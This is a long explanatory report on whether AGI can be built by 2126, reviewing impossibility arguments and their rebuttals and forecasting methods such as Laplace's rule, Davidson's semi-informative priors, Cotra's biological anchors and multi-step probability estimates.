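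Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, extend this from dialogue to intelligence as a whole. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context and have no stable set of possible states. They count a human being in a natural and social environment as a complex system. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement models, so more computing power does not help where nobody can construct an adequate model.

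This version of the argument is harder to dismiss than many of its critics suppose. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so pointing out that the brain is physical does not refute them. They also accept that their thesis is compatible with brain simulation being possible in principle. But they deny that anyone could obtain the necessary equations and starting conditions, which would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment around them.

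Their formal argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories, so someone who watches one history for long enough can learn the odds. They take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a bet multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps betting wins about as often as they lose. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a decline of about 5 percent a round, so almost everyone eventually goes broke.

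Machine learning developers fit a model to past examples and rely on future cases coming from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from different distributions, so a low error rate in training does not guarantee good performance later.

An artificial system has no guarantee of success in new situations, but that does not mean it will fail. People have no guarantee either. Doctors who trained in 1990 could not have studied the diseases that appeared in 2020, yet many of them coped. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. But by their own account the brain is a material system, and it does this without a complete mathematical model of the world. They therefore need to explain why an artificial system would need one.

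Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can do only what its model captures. But a trained program can contain general methods that work in cases nobody foresaw, as when a chess program plays well in a position that has never occurred before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess, unlike ordinary life, has fixed rules. The disagreement is then about how well general methods work in open-ended situations, which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't settle.

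A program may also do a person's work without being a good model of the person. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares machine emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only partially. But forecasts are still useful, and they have improved. If a partial emulation of human thought were good enough for skilled intellectual work, it would count as AGI, even if it left out much of the mind.

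Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks, with mixed success. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, which would make models look worse than they are. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which is more damaging to the benchmark evidence. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible.

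They do predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. They wrote this six weeks before the announcement of the Riemann proof, which was certainly not in any training data. They could still answer that mathematics is a logic system. They would then keep the prediction for conversation and practical judgement but concede a large area of intellectual work.

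### A proof that learning from people is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human cognition may be a form of computation. They argue that finding the right program by learning from human behaviour would take an impossible amount of time, and they offer a formal proof.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, she may use any present or future method of learning, and a suitable program is certain to exist. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

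Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a random choice is right 1 percent of the time. The program has to beat the random success rate by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as *n* grows, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

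The proof then connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that pair a string of *n* bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Telling the two cases apart sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The argument runs as follows:

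1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a "situation" and each single bit as a "behaviour".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the process enough times to make an unlucky result improbable.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If not, none does.
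5. That would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Real engineers have messier data than Dr. Ingenia and need much better results. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineers' problem is at least as hard as hers, and that any system built within "the next few decades or so" will be at best a "decoy" that only superficially resembles a mind. Van Rooij has since gone further, and Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes her as saying that even astronomical resources would not bring AI systems close to human-level cognition.

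Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues define 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour when they set out the task, but when they feed in the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, they let 𝒟 be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof does not rule out a method that learns human behaviour very well but fails on those artificial examples. It therefore shows only that no fast method can learn *every* pattern of this kind, which computer scientists already knew.

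Guerzhoy tests the reasoning by applying it to other tasks. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same mathematics "proves" that no program can feasibly learn to classify the pictures. Programs have done so since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

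The difference between the worst case and the actual case matters because human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar. Learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others, and a method whose biases suit the structure can succeed where a blind search would not. The patterns that no fast method can learn are known to include the output of cryptographic functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

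A defender could say that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret pad of random numbers, prediction is impossible, but people can't make that prediction either, and this doesn't count against their intelligence.

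Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is some evidence that human behaviour is not a worst case for learning, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that rigorous tests reveal many errors no person would make. Such errors support their view that the systems are not like people, but their theorem concerns the much lower bar of doing slightly better than chance.

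Even a repaired version of the proof would depend on an unproved assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, a huge class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that fast methods do not exist for all of these problems, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

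Until recently, many researchers also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard NP-hard problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, with a machine-checked proof that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. This weakens the step from "NP-hard" to "needs exponential time", but it does not make NP-hard problems easy. If the number of operations fell from 2ⁿ to 2 to the power of *n*/log₂*n*, a problem with *n* = 1,000 would still need about 10³⁰ operations instead of 10³⁰¹, which is far too many.

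Finally, the theorem is about reproducing human behaviour from examples of it, while AGI as defined here has to match human skill. Chess programs beat every human player without playing like a human. Reinforcement learning needs no record of what a person would have done, and a brain emulation would draw on anatomy as well as behaviour. Even with its gap filled, the proof would not cover those routes to AGI.

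### Doubts about present methods

Many researchers who think AGI is possible doubt that today's methods will lead to it. They point out that language models need far more examples than people do to learn most things, that the supply of good human writing is finite, and that it is hard to train models on work that no program can grade.

The most widely quoted evidence of these doubts is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, in a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) says that 24 experienced researchers produced the report. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley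 computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised the industry for investing in scale without a comparable effort to understand how the systems work. More than 60 percent of respondents expected human-like reasoning to need symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that about two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. This mix could have made the answers more pessimistic, since academics see less of the companies' unpublished work, or more impartial, since they have less to gain from optimism.

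Since the report appeared, METR's longest time horizon has grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. This is a reason to take scaling more seriously than most respondents did, but it does not show that they were wrong, because no system has yet met the definition of AGI used here. It may never be clear who was right, because developers have added reinforcement learning, software tools and teams of cooperating agents to their models as well as making them larger. If that combination produced AGI, some respondents would call it a success for current approaches and others would say it had needed new ones.

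The survey is also weak evidence about the next hundred years, because the 76 percent figure is about a method and not a date. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 10 percent chance of producing AGI by 2126, and some other method a 40 percent chance if scaling fails. The overall probability is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46 percent. If the researcher then becomes certain that scaling will fail, the probability falls only to 40 percent.

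The overall figure would fall further if the reason for the failure also affected other methods. A shortage of good text, for example, would stall language models but not a method that learned from fewer examples. But if language models stalled because nobody could work out how to give any machine sound judgement, the researcher might cut the chance for other methods from 40 percent to 25, and the overall figure would also be 25 percent. Someone who doubts that AGI can be built within a century therefore needs a reason that applies to other methods as well as current systems.

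New methods can also advance quickly. OpenAI published its first GPT language model in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of the approach, and within seven years language models dominated AI research. About fourteen more seven-year periods will pass by 2126, and nobody knows whether any of them will produce a method good enough for AGI.

### War, collapse and prohibition

AGI could be technically feasible and still not exist in 2126 because something stopped people from building it. A major war could stop them, and AI is vulnerable to one because a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips. But war can also speed up research. During the Second World War, the American army funded the ENIAC computer to calculate artillery tables.

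An interruption would have to be very long or keep recurring to prevent AGI for a century. The American economy recovered its 1929 level of output within a decade of the crash. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders counted wars and depressions among the obstacles when they estimated a 0.4 percent chance of AGI by 2043, but a ten-year delay that ruled out AGI by then would still leave most of the century. Only a collapse that destroyed much of the world's industry and knowledge, or killed most of its people, would clearly be enough.

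The harder AGI is to build, the more time there is for such an event to happen first. Suppose the risk of a permanent halt is 0.3 percent a year. The chance that a halt comes before AGI is then about 9 percent if AGI would otherwise take thirty years, and about 26 percent if it would take a hundred. People who think AGI is technically very difficult should therefore also give more weight to war and collapse.

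A lasting prohibition would need nearly every capable government to support it for decades, and the precedents are mixed. Many countries ban the cloning of human babies, and there has been no confirmed case in the thirty years since the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell. But cloning a person offers little military or commercial advantage, so biological weapons are a closer comparison. The Soviet Union joined the 1975 convention banning them, then secretly ran a huge programme for well over a decade.

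A ban on AGI would be easiest to enforce while training the best models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Enforcement would get harder if better algorithms reduced the computing power required. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a machine small enough to hide could probably run a program equivalent to a human brain, once somebody had found that program. Inspectors would then have to watch small machines as well as large ones for as long as the ban lasted.

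## How forecasters arrive at a probability

People who publish a probability for AGI offer it as a judgment, not a measurement. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), one of the most detailed attempts, calls its results "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". The case for publishing such estimates anyway is that governments, companies and students choosing a career already act on some view of how likely AGI is. When a forecaster writes down the assumptions behind an estimate, other people can change one and see how much the estimate changes.

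### A probability as a price

A credence can be understood as the price at which someone would bet. Someone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance of existing by the end of 2126 should value a ticket that pays $1 if it does, and nothing if it doesn't, at 40 cents. They should be glad to buy the ticket for less or sell it for more. The bet is a thought experiment that gives the percentage a meaning, since hardly anyone alive today could collect on the ticket and nobody knows what a dollar will buy in a world with AGI.

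Frank Ramsey used bets of this kind in the 1920s to argue that credences ought to obey the rules of probability, in what philosophers call the Dutch book argument. The philosopher Alan Hajek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees an overall loss to whoever accepts them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a small example that can be applied to AGI. Suppose someone is 51 percent sure that AGI will arrive by 2126 and also 51 percent sure that it won't. That person will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each outcome, or $1.02 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens.

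Few people would make that mistake, but it's easy to make a similar one with dates. Suppose a forecaster, in separate conversations, gives a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2126. A bookmaker could then sell the forecaster a 2050 ticket for 30 cents and buy a 2126 ticket from them for 20 cents.

| When AGI arrives | 2050 ticket | 2126 ticket | Forecaster's total |
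|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | +70¢ | −80¢ | −10¢ |
| From 2051 to 2126 | −30¢ | −80¢ | −110¢ |
| Later, or never | −30¢ | +20¢ | −10¢ |

Credences are coherent if they obey three rules. Each lies between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Anyone whose betting prices break one of these rules can be offered a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

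This is weaker than it looks as an argument about money. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit the mistake. Hajek has pointed out that a generous bookmaker could take the other side of every bet and give the incoherent person a sure profit. The price someone would pay for two bets together also doesn't always equal the sum of what they would pay for each alone. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to make both.

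Ramsey's argument works better as a point about consistency. The person who pays $1.02 for the two tickets values a guaranteed dollar at $1.02 because it comes in two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument does expose this kind of defect, provided that people's credences guide their choices in the way it assumes. The argument does not show that every incoherent belief is irrational, or that a person must have an exact credence about everything.

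The argument also doesn't show that a coherent forecast is accurate. Someone who gives AGI by 2126 a 1 percent chance and its absence 99 percent is coherent, and so is someone with the two figures reversed, even if neither has any evidence. A forecaster can use the argument to find forecasts that are inconsistent with each other, but needs evidence to choose among the many consistent sets.

Philosophers have also used Dutch books to argue for a rule about how to change a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2126 a 40 percent chance, but a 60 percent chance if some machine learns a new trade as fast as an apprentice by 2030. If that happens, and the person learns nothing else relevant, under this rule they should raise their estimate to 60 percent. A forecaster who changes a number in response to new evidence is therefore following the rule, so long as the change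 matches how much they thought beforehand that the evidence would count.

### Two coherent forecasters

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together the researchers Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning that AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass every human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's probability at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo's above 50 percent. In the conversation, Erdil said 10 to 20 percent over the next three years.

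If a ticket paying $1 in the event of the explosion cost 35 cents, Erdil, at 20 percent, would expect to gain 15 cents by selling one, and Kokotajlo would expect to gain at least 15 cents by buying it. Each bet would be sensible given the bettor's own probability, and no bookmaker could devise a set of bets that guaranteed either of them a loss.

Whether an explosion happens by the end of 2028 should shift trust between Erdil and Kokotajlo, but it is unlikely to settle who was right. Erdil gives an explosion by then a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo gives it at least 50 percent. If it doesn't happen, someone who had trusted the two equally should favour Erdil by at least 8 to 5, or about 62 percent. If it does, the same person should favour Kokotajlo by at least 5 to 2.

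Erdil's and Kokotajlo's reasons are more informative than their numbers. Both describe a feedback loop in which AI systems make much better use of a fixed stock of computing power, and each improvement makes the next easier to find. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this loop to run for long. Kokotajlo thinks that companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably speed up a great deal. He expects weaknesses such as today's systems' need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

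An overall figure above 50 percent requires high confidence at both stages. For instance, an 80 percent chance of automating the research in time and a 65 percent chance that this sets off an explosion give 0.80 × 0.65, or 52 percent. Someone who accepts the 80 percent but thinks an explosion is only 25 percent likely to follow gets Erdil's 20 percent. Two people can therefore agree about how fast AI research is becoming automated and still disagree about whether an explosion will follow.

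Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had argued that AGI was three decades away. The two dates may not refer to quite the same thing, but a forecaster who has seen AI progress quickly since then has good reason to move an estimate earlier. Neither Erdil nor Kokotajlo thought the gap between 20 and 50 percent was huge, and they agreed that either figure was high enough to require serious planning.

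### Laplace's rule

Davidson's method starts from much less evidence. Davidson asks what probability someone should give to AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had since heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that nobody had built AGI. Here AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money, which is a somewhat higher standard than matching skilled people at any price.

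The starting point is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about the sun. Someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past *t* days wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Simply dividing sunrises by days would give 100 percent after a single morning, which is far too confident. Laplace's rule is

probability of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

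Laplace derived the rule by assuming that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every possible value of this chance is equally likely at the outset. The probability that the sun rises the next day is then 1/2 before any sunrise has been observed, 2/3 after one and 3/4 after two. It gets closer to 1 with each further sunrise but never reaches it.

To apply the rule to AGI, forecasters can treat each year since 1956 as a failed trial. That gives 70 failures and no successes by the end of 2026, so the estimated chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72.

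The rule gives absurd results for earlier years, even though that estimate sounds modest. It puts the chance of AGI at 50 percent in the first year of research and 91 percent within the first ten. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83 percent, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99 percent.

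Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* illustrates the problem with Laplace's rule using the example of a new building. The rule implies that something that has lasted a month should be expected to last roughly another month. But people expect a month-old building to last much longer, because they know that buildings usually stand for many years. Similarly, people who know a little history expect ambitious research projects to rarely succeed in their first year.

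### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces the 2 with a number *N* that reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. The chance of success in the first year, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability, is 1/*N*. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(*N* + *n*).

To find the chance over a longer period, one first multiplies together the chances that each year fails. The next year fails with probability (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), the year after that with probability (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, so the chance that all of the next *m* years fail is just the first top divided by the last bottom. The chance that AGI arrives within *m* years is therefore

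1 − (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With 70 failures by the end of 2026 and 100 years to go, the formula gives the following results.

| First-trial probability | Wait for an even chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance in 2027 | Chance by 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1 in 72 | 58% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1 in 170 | 37% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1 in 370 | 21% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1 in 1,070 | 9% |

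In this model, the seventy years of failure that people often cite as a reason to think AGI is remote should greatly lower the estimates only of those who expected AGI to be easy. The annual chance falls by a factor of 36 for someone who began at 1/2, but by only about a fifth for someone who expected the work to take centuries and began at 1/300.

The method gives a chance below 5 percent by 2126 only if *N* is more than about 1,830, which means that someone in 1956 would have expected to wait over 1,800 years for an even chance of AGI. A sceptic could also reach a low figure by giving a lot of weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built, or by using evidence that the method leaves out.

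The estimate depends almost entirely on *N*, which Davidson chooses by looking at reference classes. Some critics deny that AGI belongs to any useful one. Davidson gives the most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. Such fields have sometimes succeeded quickly. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but they had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Davidson admits that the list of examples favours successes, but thinks it justifies at least a 5 percent chance of AGI in the first fifty years of effort. This puts *N* at no more than about 1,000.

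The class of technologies that transformed work and society, by contrast, limits how high the estimate can go. Davidson counts only two such developments in 10,000 years, the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. That is one every 5,000 years, and *N* = 5,000 would give AGI less than a 2 percent chance by 2126. But Davidson assumes that these developments are more likely in years when technology in general is advancing faster, which puts the chance of one in 1957 somewhere between 1 in 40 and 1 in 130. Since AGI is only one form such a development might take, Davidson prefers a first-trial probability of at most 1/100. The upper limit for AGI by 2126 is then 37 percent, almost twenty times what it would be without this debatable assumption about how history works.

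Davidson uses famous mathematical conjectures as another reference class because AGI may need one deep insight. This class gives a 25 percent chance by 2100, but Davidson trusts it least. Davidson also considers other exciting technologies now under development, as a check against predicting far more breakthroughs than actually occur. Davidson weighs all of this and puts *N* between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the best guess. Davidson calls each argument fairly weak and says a reasonable person's estimate could differ by a factor of three or more.

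The formula also needs a start date for serious attempts. Starting the count in 2000, when Davidson thinks the computing power to match a brain first became affordable, leaves 26 failures instead of 70. This raises the chance of AGI by 2126 only from 21 to 24 percent if *N* = 300, but from 58 to 79 percent with Laplace's value of 2.

Finally, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. A handful of people worked on AI in 1960 and many thousands do today, so a calendar year now contains much more research. Davidson therefore also counts each fixed percentage increase in the total amount of research as one trial, and does the same with computing power. When research grows by 4 percent a year, a typical rate for a scientific field, a year contains one trial, and faster growth produces more trials per year. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when counting calendar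 years, 8 percent when counting research and 15 percent when counting computation.

The published result averages these versions, with some weight on the possibility that AGI is impossible. Its central probability of AGI by 2100 is 20 percent, with a range from 5 to 35. Davidson chose the initial weights by intuition, then adjusted them because AGI has not yet been developed. This lowered the weight on versions that made early AGI more likely and slightly raised the weight on impossibility. If someone had begun with 10 percent on impossibility and 90 percent on *N* = 300, seventy years without AGI would raise the weight on impossibility only to about 12 percent.

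### What the isolated forecaster doesn't know

Davidson's forecaster knows nothing about AI systems such as chess programs or language models. Davidson left this evidence out to separate what general history suggests from what AI systems can do, and offers the result as a starting point to adjust. In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were clearly far from AGI. By late 2026 the missing evidence includes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's 27-hour time horizon, and many forecasters would now raise the figures to account for it.

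How far recent progress should raise the estimate depends partly on the starting point. If someone decides that the evidence of this progress is eight times as likely if AGI is coming by 2126 as if it isn't, 9 percent becomes 43 percent, 21 percent becomes 68, and 37 percent becomes 83. Two people who agree on how to weigh the evidence could still end up forty percentage points apart because one chose *N* = 1,000 and the other chose *N* = 100.

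The model also assumes that success is equally likely in every trial, but a project with many steps can't succeed in its first week. Davidson compared the results with models in which researchers must finish several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the original model's, because someone who doesn't know how many steps are left must allow that there may be only one. The comparison covered only a few kinds of model, and Davidson does not regard it as conclusive.

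The reference classes are also so broad that a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI would leave the estimate unchanged, even though it might move the actual date by decades. This weakness matters more for this subject than for most. Because the method spreads the probability fairly evenly over the trials, it also cannot represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. A forecaster who thinks they know what AGI still requires, and when someone will supply it, needs a different kind of model.

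### From computing power to a date

The most influential model of that kind is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which she circulated as a draft at Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when someone could afford that much.

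Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training would require. Her anchors range from everything a brain computes while a person grows up, roughly 10²⁴ operations, to everything that nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to anchors between the two, which assume a model about as powerful as a brain and use existing machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. She then combined the anchors into one probability distribution and added forecasts for the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount that companies would spend.

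A simplified version shows how such a model produces a date. Suppose the training would take 10³⁵ operations with today's algorithms, and the most that anyone can afford is 10²⁵. That is a shortfall of a factor of ten billion, or about 33 doublings. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the amount needed at the same rate, a dollar buys twice as much training every fifteen months. At constant spending, the training becomes affordable in about 42 years, and even the full computation of evolution, 10⁴¹ operations, does so in about 66.

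Cotra's model gave high probabilities for the century as a whole, about 50 percent by the 2050s and 80 percent by 2100, because computing power eventually passes almost any requirement if the trends last. A sceptic can doubt that they will last, since 66 years at that pace would make computation tens of millions of times cheaper, or that enough computation will produce AGI. Cotra assigned some probability to none of the anchors being high enough, but the model has no separate stage at which researchers might have the computing power and still fail to find the right idea.

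Cotra's forecast for algorithms has proved the least accurate. She expected better algorithms to halve the necessary computation every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Putting that rate into the simplified version shortens the wait from about 42 years to 17. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from around 2050 to around 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating research would be enough to transform the world.

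Training runs that used more computation than a human brain does while growing up have not produced AGI, which counts against the lowest anchor. A better algorithm might need no more computation than a child does, but each larger run that falls short makes the lowest estimates a little less likely, much as each year without AGI lowers the annual chance in Davidson's model.

The biological comparison was most useful when AI systems could do so little that nobody could measure how close they were to AGI. Forecasters can now extrapolate from measured abilities, such as METR's time horizon. This avoids guessing what evolution computed, but it requires them to judge whether the ability to complete longer software tasks leads to AGI.

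### Multiplying the steps

A low estimate can come from the same sort of evidence. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest about the future of AI, and its judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argued to the judges that their estimates were far too high. Both authors worked in AI, Ari Allyn-Feuer directing AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders as a research engineer at OpenAI. Sanders had also placed highly in several forecasting competitions.

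They listed ten things that must all happen, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

| What must happen by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| It costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
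| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not stop it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions do not stop it | 95% | 0.4% |

The definition accounts for much of the low result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were estimating when AI would do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and on a large scale. They say an expensive superhuman AGI would not count. AGI as defined here needs no robots, no $25 limit and no worldwide build-up of chip factories. Leaving out those three steps and keeping all their other figures gives about 9 percent, more than twenty times their estimate. This is only a rough conversion, because they estimated each later figure on the assumption that the omitted steps had happened. It does bring the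 estimate of these two outside sceptics close to the lower end of the judges' range.

The $25 limit lowers the estimate most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and guess that AGI will probably need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They estimate that today's chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and that engineers will improve them by at most a factor of 100. But Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough, which is at least 100,000 times less than their figure for the brain. If someone accepted his figure and raised the 16 percent to 80, the final probability would be 2 percent instead of 0.4.

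Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 90 percent each give 35 percent, and ten at 80 percent give 11 percent. Ten at about 58 percent each would give their estimate of 0.4 percent. Low odds are reasonable if every step is necessary, since a plan with ten independent weak points is likely to fail. The estimate will be too low if the list leaves out other ways to succeed.

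Critics of the estimate argue that a great success at one step can make up for a disappointment at another, just as a student who needs an average of 50 percent across five exams can fail one and still pass overall by doing well in the rest. If each exam is a coin toss, the chance of passing all five is about 3 percent, but the chance of reaching the average may be close to a half. Likewise, algorithms much more efficient than the brain would need fewer chips and less power, and could run cheaply on ordinary hardware. An AGI that was good at research but clumsy in the physical world could help design robots.

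Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they allowed for this. Their steps are generic, so any algorithm would satisfy the first one, and their figures are conditional, so they already assume that a world close to AGI would build factories much faster than ours does. They also assigned such a world higher risks of war and regulation. The reply is methodologically sound, which leaves the individual numbers in dispute. For example, they estimate a 40 percent chance that nobody will have made good robots by 2043, given that someone has invented AGI that learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. That looks high to anyone who expects AGI to speed up engineering, but reasonable to someone who expects robots to need years of slow trials in the real world.

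The same arithmetic can produce a high probability of AGI. To predict that there will be no AGI by 2126, a forecaster could list the routes that must all fail. If there are three, and each has a 70 percent chance of failing independently of the others, there is a 34 percent chance that all three fail and a 66 percent chance of AGI. But if the failures share a cause, each failure makes the next more likely. With conditional chances of failure of 70, 85 and 95 percent, the probability of AGI drops to 43 percent.

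## The objection that AGI is a black swan

Forecasters such as Davidson and Cotra get their numbers by extending past records of years of research without AGI, computing prices or earlier technologies. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, argues that this approach fails for the events that matter most. If AGI is one of those events, a probability based on the past may be worth very little. The argument is stronger against predictions of what AGI will do than against predictions of whether it will arrive.

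### Taleb's definition and the turkey

Europeans once thought all swans were white, because every swan they had seen was white. Then they reached Australia and found a black one. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, Taleb uses the name for an event that meets three conditions:

1. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility.
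2. It has an extreme impact.
3. After it happens, people invent explanations that make it look predictable.

His examples include the First World War, the fall of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the internet.

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) illustrates the danger with a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days. Each meal is further evidence that people care about the turkey's welfare, so the evidence looks strongest just before the farmer kills it on day 1,001. After 1,000 meals, Laplace's rule would put the chance of another at 1,001 in 1,002. Taleb thinks banks made this mistake before the 2008 crisis. A friend of his bought risky mortgage loans after hearing that thirty years of history showed the trade was safe.

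The turkey's record was misleading because it covered only one turkey. Anyone with data on earlier turkeys could have made a good forecast. The example is therefore a warning about choosing the wrong reference class as much as a warning against probabilities. Taleb could answer that a truly new event has no earlier cases to consult, which is true of AGI if only earlier AGIs count as cases.

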